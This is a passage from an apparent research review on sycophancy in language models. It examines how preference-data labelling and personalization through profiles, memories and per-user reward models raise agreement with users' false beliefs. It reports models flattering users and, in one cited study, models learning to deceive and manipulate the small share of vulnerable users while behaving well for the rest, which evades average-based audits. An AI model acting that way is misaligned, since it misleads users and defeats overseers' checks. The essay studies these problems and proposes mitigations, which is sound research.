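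The three datasets seem to offer a test of the conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophancy, because their raters were recruited and instructed differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe HH-RLHF's workers as choosing answers as if they had written the requests. Anthropic's paper on the data, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), says that the workers wrote the requests themselves. They chatted with a model about any topic or task they liked, saw two answers at each turn and continued with the one they preferred.

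Anthropic asked these workers to choose the more helpful and honest answer and told them that "lying isn't helpful". It didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred answers with broken web links. At one stage, about 20 workers had supplied roughly 80% of the data, so the results may reflect the habits of a small group.

Chatbot Arena also combines the two roles. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), visitors type any prompt they like and vote on the two answers. The site gives them no marking criteria because its designers thought a consistent standard would be hard to apply across so many people. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't simply reward a model's reputation.

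For the Community Alignment dataset, 3,603 people in five countries started some conversations from ready-made prompts and others from their own, then wrote all later prompts themselves (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). They were instructed to "rely solely on your own opinion" and to rank answers by their personal preferences, values and interests.

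The dataset with the weakest coupling therefore has the smallest gap, as the conjecture predicts. But Community Alignment also differs from the other datasets in its countries, topics and answers. One model wrote all four answers to each prompt, usually under a single instruction to make them represent diverse values. The answers may therefore have differed in outlook but agreed with the user to a similar degree. The 70% tie rate fits this explanation, although the gap is still smaller than in the other datasets when ties are left out.

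Two features of the data don't fit the conjecture well. If raters' own opinions drove the preference for agreement, it should be strongest in Community Alignment, where the instructions asked only for opinions, but it isn't. Coupling also can't explain why Chatbot Arena's gap on invalid moral claims was 20 points larger than HH-RLHF's, because raters wrote the prompts in both. A Chatbot Arena visitor may be asking about a real quarrel, while a paid HH-RLHF worker may have invented a question to keep the conversation going. If so, how much raters care about a claim could matter more than whether they wrote it.

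Community Alignment would allow a cleaner comparison between the ready-made opening prompts and those that raters wrote themselves, because the raters, the instructions and the model writing the answers would be the same for both. However, Community Alignment excluded politics, health and misinformation from the ready-made prompts, so few of them are likely to contain a false belief. The comparison would require adding prompts that do.

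### Authors and outsiders rating the same answers

PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, is also author-coupled, because each participant scored the answers in their own conversations from 1 to 100. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) asked outsiders to score some of the same answers for *Same Words, Different Judgments*, a study comparing judgments of text and speech. They selected 100 exchanges with two answers each, and about nine Americans read and scored each answer.

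Participants scored the answers in their own conversations 0.41 points lower on average than outsiders did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so participants were not much more generous than outsiders.

The result is weak evidence about false beliefs in particular. Suppose one exchange in 20 contains a false belief, one of its two answers endorses it, and authors score that answer 20 points higher than outsiders would. The average across all answers would rise by only half a point, too little for this study to detect. Such exchanges may have been even rarer, because the researchers used conversations without a set controversial topic and removed anything offensive or distressing.

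*Chatbot Arena* similarly reports that visitors' votes were highly consistent with the labels experts gave some of the same data. But visitors and experts could agree about which answers are good in most cases and still disagree systematically about the few answers that correct the user.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI used for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o were author-coupled too, and the company thinks they probably contributed to the flattery that made it withdraw the update. Users normally give these ratings to a single reply without seeing an alternative, whereas a Chatbot Arena visitor who is wrong may see a correction beside the flattering answer. Weak preferences for agreement in side-by-side votes therefore don't guarantee that thumbs-up data are equally safe.

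### Whether the data record what raters believe

A comparison of authors and outsiders can't identify self-agreement unless it records what the outsiders believed. Most preference datasets show only the user's view, and only if the user states it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the data available to researchers usually consist of prompts, answers and choices, often with timestamps but not always with a rater identifier. HH-RLHF doesn't link choices to individual workers, so researchers can't infer a worker's opinions from their other choices.

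Community Alignment has more of the necessary information. It records raters' political orientation and includes a written explanation of the choice for 44% of comparisons. At least ten people rated the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could therefore check whether left-leaning and right-leaning raters choose different answers to the same prompt.

Political orientation is only a rough guide to what someone believes about a particular claim. Two self-described centrists may disagree about whether a landlord deserves bad reviews. The simplest way to learn raters' views of a claim is to ask them before they see the answers. Asking afterwards would be less reliable because a persuasive answer may already have changed their minds.

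Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and show how strongly raters' values can differ. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among a balanced answer, two answers reflecting opposite values and a model's default answer. One example contrasts religious and secular replies to someone struggling with a loss. Balanced preferences were the most common, but substantial numbers of people in every country favoured each side.

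When writing in English, the 21 language models in the study nearly always gave answers that favoured secular values and individual autonomy. When researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets on average contained one that reflected traditional values. In the other sets, raters with traditional values had no answer that resembled their views, so their votes can't show whether they would have preferred one. A dataset can therefore show little similarity bias because the answers are too similar to each other.

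### Votes without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues offer a rival explanation for patterns in the votes: many votes don't reflect a settled preference. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish raters who have no preference from raters who construct one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A third group has real preferences but reads the question differently, for example by taking "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when the researchers meant informative. Only stable preferences about the intended question are straightforward to use for training.

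In experiments on PRISM and on PluriHarms, a set of judgments about harm, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters' votes therefore leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. This doesn't show that the remaining verdicts are more accurate, because people who answer inconsistently may also hold different values from other raters.

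The PRISM comparison also shows how little a single rating reveals. Among outsiders who read the answers, the reliability of one person's score was 0.24, where 1 would mean that the score depended only on the answer. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Four raters bring it to 0.56 and nine to 0.74. In HH-RLHF, only one person rated each prompt.

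Random votes would make a preference for agreement look weaker than it is. If a third of HH-RLHF's untied votes were random, the more agreeable answer must have won 63% of the rest to reach 59% overall. Constructed preferences could make the preference look stronger. A rater with no view on a moral question may adopt the user's description of it and then choose the answer that fits. Researchers could test this by showing raters the same answers with the user's claim phrased neutrally. If the preference for agreement disappeared, the original phrasing would have created it.

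Consistency checks alone can't remove similarity bias. A rater who always favours answers that match their opinion will pass every check, as will one who always takes "helpful" to mean supportive.

### Collecting better ratings

The most direct response to author-coupled labelling is to have independent people rate the answers, but no experiment in this literature has changed only who does the rating. Sharma's crowdworkers were independent and still had trouble with the harder misconceptions. Outsiders also know less about what the author wanted. A developer could ask authors to judge whether an answer met their need and outsiders to judge whether its claims are true.

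Adding raters also helps only if most of them know the answer. A majority of five independent raters is right 68% of the time if each has a 60% chance of recognising the truth, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

Recording raters' views would let researchers measure how much raters favour outputs they agree with, and correct for it. Community Alignment records raters' political orientation, but Zhang and colleagues used this information only to describe the raters, and no one has yet compared the votes with raters' views on specific claims.

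Zhang and colleagues recruited a second wave of raters from underrepresented groups and selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but this didn't balance them politically. In the Italian subset, 24% of raters described themselves as left-leaning and 10% as right-leaning. Political balance would matter for contested questions, but it shouldn't decide the answers to factual ones.

A balanced panel also needs different answers to choose from. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then used a model judge to label preferences for particular values, and fine-tuned models on those labels. Models trained on answers sampled in the usual way mostly reflected the chosen values only slightly more than the original models did. Those trained on the diverse answers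 usually won 70% to 90% of comparisons on those values. Diverse answers help a model learn what raters value, including any preference for answers that resemble their own style or views, so they don't protect accuracy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing finished datasets and giving less weight to groups of votes that reward unwarranted agreement, but they haven't trained a model on data corrected this way. Sharma and colleagues had some success with changing the reward model's input. They added a user's request for truthful answers, and the assistant's acceptance, before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. The reward model then selected less sycophantic answers, though it still did much worse than an ideal reward model on the misconceptions.

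Developers already check some ratings against known answers, but mostly to catch people who aren't paying attention. A careful rater with a false belief would pass both of the following checks. In Community Alignment's training phase, 9.4% of tasks offered one relevant answer alongside irrelevant ones, such as a recipe and a joke, and Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two or more. Broukhim and colleagues used a similar check, and 5 of the 53 people who rated text failed it.

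A more useful check would show raters a user's false claim with two answers, one accurate and one that agrees persuasively. Sharma and colleagues compiled misconceptions that could supply the false claims, although they recommend a larger set with more thorough fact-checking. Developers could then see which raters reward agreement over truth, and on which subjects. They could also pay raters for accuracy, since such payments made people's guesses about others less self-centred in the cola experiment by Epley and colleagues. The test items would have to look like ordinary ones, or raters might be accurate only when they expected a check.

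## Models fitted to individual users

The datasets in the previous section pool many people's votes to train one model for everyone. Developers also personalize a model's answers to one user through a profile, remembered conversations or that user's own ratings. A personalized assistant can learn that a user likes short answers, but also what the user believes and which answers will match those beliefs.

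### How developers personalize a model

The most common method leaves the model unchanged and adds text about the user to the prompt. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude collect details from past conversations and use them in later ones, often by default. Some systems condense the history into a short profile, while others store it as separate notes and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new question.

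Developers can also personalize the reward model. An ordinary reward model calculates r(x, y), a predicted score for answer y to prompt x. A personalized one calculates r(x, y, u), where u is the user, so the same answer can score differently for different users. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts one user's choices instead of the average rater's.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalization methods. Training a separate reward model for each user worked well, but it needs many ratings from each person. The most accurate method trained one reward model on everybody's ratings, with a set of adjustable numbers to represent each user. It learned from both each user's own choices and what users had in common, and it was up to 6% more accurate than separate models.

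A model for a new user has few ratings to learn from. The best method for this case trained a model to predict many people's preferences from small samples of ratings. With 30 to 300 ratings from a new user, it was nearly as accurate as a separate model trained on the full set of about 100,000.

An assistant can also infer preferences from a user's writing. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called PROSE. The assistant attempts a writing task that the user has already done, compares the two texts, and revises a written description of the user's preferences until its text matches the user's or it runs out of attempts. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and drops any part that the user's other texts don't support. PROSE performed 33% better than an earlier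 method in tests where GPT-4o played the users.

### What pooled ratings cancel out

In the earlier example where 60% of raters held view A, pooling the votes gave answer A an advantage of only 0.24, because most of the opposing votes cancelled out. A reward model that is given each rater's identity can fit each group separately. It gives A an advantage of 1.39 for users who hold view A and a disadvantage of the same size for those who hold view B.

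Fitting a model to an individual user is an improvement if the user's preference is between, for example, a short answer and a long one. People reasonably differ in how much they know, what tone they like and what they value. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a pooled reward serves an average user who doesn't represent any real person well.

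People with unusual preferences lose the most when a reward model pools everyone's preferences. One dataset that Dong and colleagues used had eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority in only 33% of comparisons. A reward model that predicted the majority perfectly would be wrong about this user two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance. A separate reward model for this user captured their preferences, while the most accurate method overall did so only partly. Personalization made little difference for summaries of Reddit posts, because each of the five annotators agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time.

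However, pooling also cancels out individual mistakes. Suppose that one user in 100 believes a certain false claim, and that everyone picks the answer matching their own belief 80% of the time. An answer endorsing the claim then wins about 21% of the pooled votes, so the pooled reward is 1.35 higher for the correction. A reward fitted only to the believer's votes is 1.39 higher for the false answer. A model trained on the pooled reward would usually correct this user, while one trained on the user's own reward would usually agree, because the formula treats a false belief the same way as a preference for brevity.

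### Training on users' own feedback

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on one real person's ratings and then measured its truthfulness. Dong and colleagues ran a similar experiment with reward models. They took one already trained in safety and reasoning, trained it further on a single user's preferences, and tested whether it still ranked better answers above worse ones. It predicted the user's choices better in the two datasets with the sharpest disagreements, but its performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. There was little change either way on the Reddit summaries.

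A reward model that is worse at recognising sound reasoning could train a language model to make more errors, but this is a different problem from training it to agree with the user. Both datasets where performance fell also used artificial users, which in one dataset were other reward models.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on simulated users' feedback. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded this behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A model can therefore learn to treat users differently without a separate reward for each, as long as the conversation reveals what kind of user it is dealing with. An audit of average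 behaviour alone could easily miss this, since at least 98% of users would see nothing wrong.

### Remembered conversations and profiles

Most of the evidence on personalization and agreement comes from studies that add information to a model's prompt without further training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 38 students in the US, who each sent GPT-4.1 Mini an average of 90 questions over two weeks.

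The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, giving them a student's conversations, a memory profile distilled from those conversations, or neither. They adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts in which forum users had blamed the poster. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. A model judged the replies, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

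The table shows how often each model's replies were sycophantic without any context, and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | Without context | Added by conversations | Added by memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

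GPT-4.1 Mini seems less affected by profiles than Gemini partly because it was already sycophantic most of the time. In each of the three models that profiles affected, sycophancy rose by between half and two-thirds of the maximum possible increase.

The profiles may not have caused all of this. They came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which the plain conversations lacked, and Jain and colleagues think the instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Extra text can also raise sycophancy by itself. Conversations unrelated to the user raised it by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama's results are the least reliable, because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of the students' conversations that made the model produce nonsense.

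In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on political topics, and the students rated how closely the explanations reflected their own views. Giving the models a student's conversations made no significant difference to these ratings on average. But when the model could infer the student's views accurately, the ratings rose by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini on a four-point scale.

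### When the profile fits the claim

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether profiles also increase agreement with claims that a model should challenge. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people and sent the messages to 14 models. Each message contained a claim that someone with that person's background might make. The table shows how the rate of inappropriate agreement changed when other text came before the message.

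| Text before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person making the claim | +6.97 |
| The same profile, then that person's conversations | +3.53 |
| The same profile, then maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 |
| Personal conversations without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Maths, science and coding questions alone | −1.45 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |

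The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. The increase was no smaller when the user's claim had serious consequences.

Another person's profile had little effect, so having a profile doesn't by itself explain the increase in agreement. The model may use a matching profile to infer what the user wants to hear, or the profile may make the claim more credible, for example by showing that a user who claims to know about engines is a mechanic. But another person's conversations did increase agreement, perhaps because any personal talk encourages a supportive tone.

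The people were artificial, and the researchers wrote each person's claims to elicit agreement from a model. Profiles in everyday use are often irrelevant to the user's question, so their average effect may be smaller.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects with questions that contained factual errors related to the user's interests. Models were scored from 0 (fully sycophantic) to 100 (fully resistant). Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 and Qwen3-32B scored 92. Across four memory systems, GPT-4o-mini scored between 38 and 44, and Qwen3-32B between 52 and 60. The models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The memory systems also retrieved memories when none were relevant.

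### Advisers and debating partners

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that the effect of giving a model a user's profile depends on what the model is doing. They gave nine models the same prompts with and without a randomly chosen description of the user's personality and circumstances. A model judge compared the two replies. If the description made no difference, the judge should have picked the personalized reply 50% of the time.

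When users asked for personal advice, the judge found the personalized reply more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs and more tentative in 70%. But it found that reply more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%, so the models usually questioned that view more when they knew something about the user. In disputes where Reddit users had blamed the person asking, personalized replies were again warmer and more tentative but assigned about the same amount of blame.

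The models also debated users. When the user disagreed with the model's position, the judge rated the personalized reply more open to the user's view in 73% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalization makes models more independent as advisers but less so as peers.

The second half of that conclusion depends on how the researchers classified tentative language. They counted openness as a loss of independence in debates, where the judge's instructions defined it by words such as "might" and "perhaps", but they counted similar language in advice as a matter of tone. A model can phrase its disagreement more gently without changing its position.

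Another test measured changes of position directly in a ten-round debate, with one model playing both sides. Giving the model a profile of its opponent did not make it switch sides significantly more often. It did switch more often when the opponent also included personal experiences in every argument, but this changed the arguments, so the profile alone can't explain the result.

Kelley and Riedl also asked law and philosophy questions in which the user firmly believed a wrong answer, and profiles did not consistently increase agreement. Their profiles were random and usually unrelated to the question, which may explain why this result seems to contradict *OP-Bench*. Bhattacharjee's mismatched profiles also made little difference. These studies suggest that stored information mainly increases agreement with false claims when it is relevant to the claim. Jain's advice scenarios don't fit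 this pattern, since they weren't based on the students' conversations, but the model there was also told to personalize.

### Political identity and stated opinion

A personalized assistant may know a user's background without knowing their opinion on the question. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested these two kinds of information separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about policy. Some prompts described the user's political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", some gave a personal opinion with no sign of the user's identity, and others included both or neither. Three model judges rated each comment on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

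The researchers measured the gap between a model's comments when the information about the user pointed right and when it pointed left. For Kimi-K2.5, the gap was 15.8 points for identity and −5.2 for opinion, where the negative value means the model moved away from the user's stated view. Llama-3.3-70B adapted more to opinion than to identity, with gaps of 10.3 and 4.6 points. Across the 13 models, the ranking by identity gap and the ranking by opinion gap had a correlation of −0.76, so a test that uses only stated opinions could pass a model that adapts strongly to identity.

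A user's identity sometimes outweighed what they had written. When a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved about seven points to the right. This is poor personalization as well as a political slant, because the models are responding to a stereotype of the group instead of the person.

Users may find this kind of slant hard to notice. The judges found that 9% of comments left out one side's facts or arguments when the model had no information about the user, compared with 20% when it had information about the user's group and 28% when it had information about their opinion.

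The identity descriptions summarised each group's political profile as well as its demographics, so the models had more information than a label. A user's age or occupation alone would probably have a weaker effect. The judges' scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63 on a sample of 100 comments).

### Personal style, shared facts

These results suggest letting users decide an answer's style and goals while keeping the facts the same for everyone. Kelley and Riedl similarly propose that personalization should change how a model communicates but not its accuracy. Gârbacea argues for "bounded personalization", which allows individual differences within safety limits that apply to all users.

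Adding a shared score for accuracy to a personal score would not enforce such a division. If the accurate answer gains one point for accuracy but the user's ratings favour the agreeing answer by 1.39, the agreeing answer still wins by 0.39. The system would have to reject answers that mislead the user first, then use the personal score to choose among the rest. Developers could also ask users to compare only answers that make the same claims in different styles, so that their votes can't reward agreement.

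However, style and accuracy may be hard to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In one of the two datasets where Dong's reward models became worse at reasoning, the users differed only in the expertise, detail and style they wanted.

Three invented examples show how well the division works. In the first, a home cook asks whether searing a steak seals in the juices. It doesn't, although browning improves the flavour. A beginner may need an explanation of searing and a chef may want the chemistry, but both should learn that the claim is false. If the cook prefers short answers, a model might reply only "Sear it on a high heat for flavour", which is true but leaves the cook's mistake uncorrected. Rejecting false statements is therefore not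 enough, because an answer can also mislead by omission.

Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to move his mother into a care home without telling his sister. His values should influence the advice, since people reasonably disagree about how much they owe their parents. But his preferences don't determine whether he broke a promise to his sister, or how she is likely to feel. Her interests matter too, and the function r(x, y, u) omits them because she never rates the answer. Omitting them could do harm, since people in Cheng's experiments became less willing to apologise after a supportive reply. The model should also rely on the values the man has expressed rather than guess them from his religion or politics.

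The division is least clear in medicine. A woman with high blood pressure asks whether she can stop taking her tablets because she feels well. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so feeling well isn't evidence that she no longer needs treatment. This is true for everyone, but the right advice also depends on her age, her other illnesses and any side effects. A 90-year-old whose tablets make her dizzy may have good reason to ask her doctor about a lower dose, while a 50-year-old who has had a stroke has a strong reason to continue. Her goals matter too, because some people will accept a higher risk to avoid side effects.

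A model that ignored her profile would give her worse advice, so keeping personal information away from factual questions is the wrong rule. A more useful test is whether a detail is evidence about the answer, as her stroke is. Her suspicion that drug companies exaggerate the danger may affect how the model should explain its answer, but it isn't evidence about what the answer is.

Researchers could test whether a model makes this distinction by changing one part of the woman's profile at a time. If they change only her opinion of drug companies, the substance of the advice should stay the same. If they change only her medical history, the advice should change where the history matters. A model that ignores profiles would pass the first test and fail the second.

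### Personalizing without more false agreement

Sun and colleagues developed a method that limits the influence of a user's history when it seems to distort the facts. The system processes each question with and without the history and records the difference in the model's internal activity. A simple classifier estimates how likely the history is to interfere with a factual answer. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system subtracts the difference, so the model continues roughly as if it had not seen the history. Otherwise, it makes a smaller adjustment that can strengthen or weaken the history's influence.

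The tests used 1,000 questions, half of them personal questions that required the user's history and half factual questions with the same answer for everyone. They covered three small models and four ways of adding the history. On average, the method raised accuracy on the factual questions from 24% to 79%, while accuracy on the personal questions fell from 36% to 35%.

This is the best evidence so far that a system can keep most of the benefit of personalization without the factual errors. But the researchers trained the classifier on factual questions that the model got wrong because of the user's history and personal questions that it answered better because of it. The classifier may therefore have learned mainly to tell factual questions from personal ones. The blood pressure question is both, and subtracting the effect of the woman's history would remove the information about her stroke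 along with her opinions. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, so outside developers can't add it to a commercial model that they use only through an online service.

Simpler filters have worked less well. Hu and colleagues tried discarding less relevant memories and compressing the rest, but this helped only partly and often made the assistant worse at using information about the user when it was needed.

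Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with false claims. Developers could also add this penalty to a personal reward, but nobody has tried it.

Some models may already avoid the problem. Profiles did not significantly increase sycophancy in GPT-5.1, and they raised inappropriate agreement by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus. But neither study measured whether these models made good use of the profiles, and a model that ignored them would get the same result. Testing each model with changed opinions in the profile, and then with changed circumstances, would show whether it uses profiles well or ignores them.

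Jain and colleagues suggest letting users see which memories shaped an answer and limit how much the assistant personalizes. An assistant could also compare its answer with one written without the user's history, and check any differences before replying. For the woman with high blood pressure, it should keep differences that come from her stroke but remove any that come from her opinion of drug companies.
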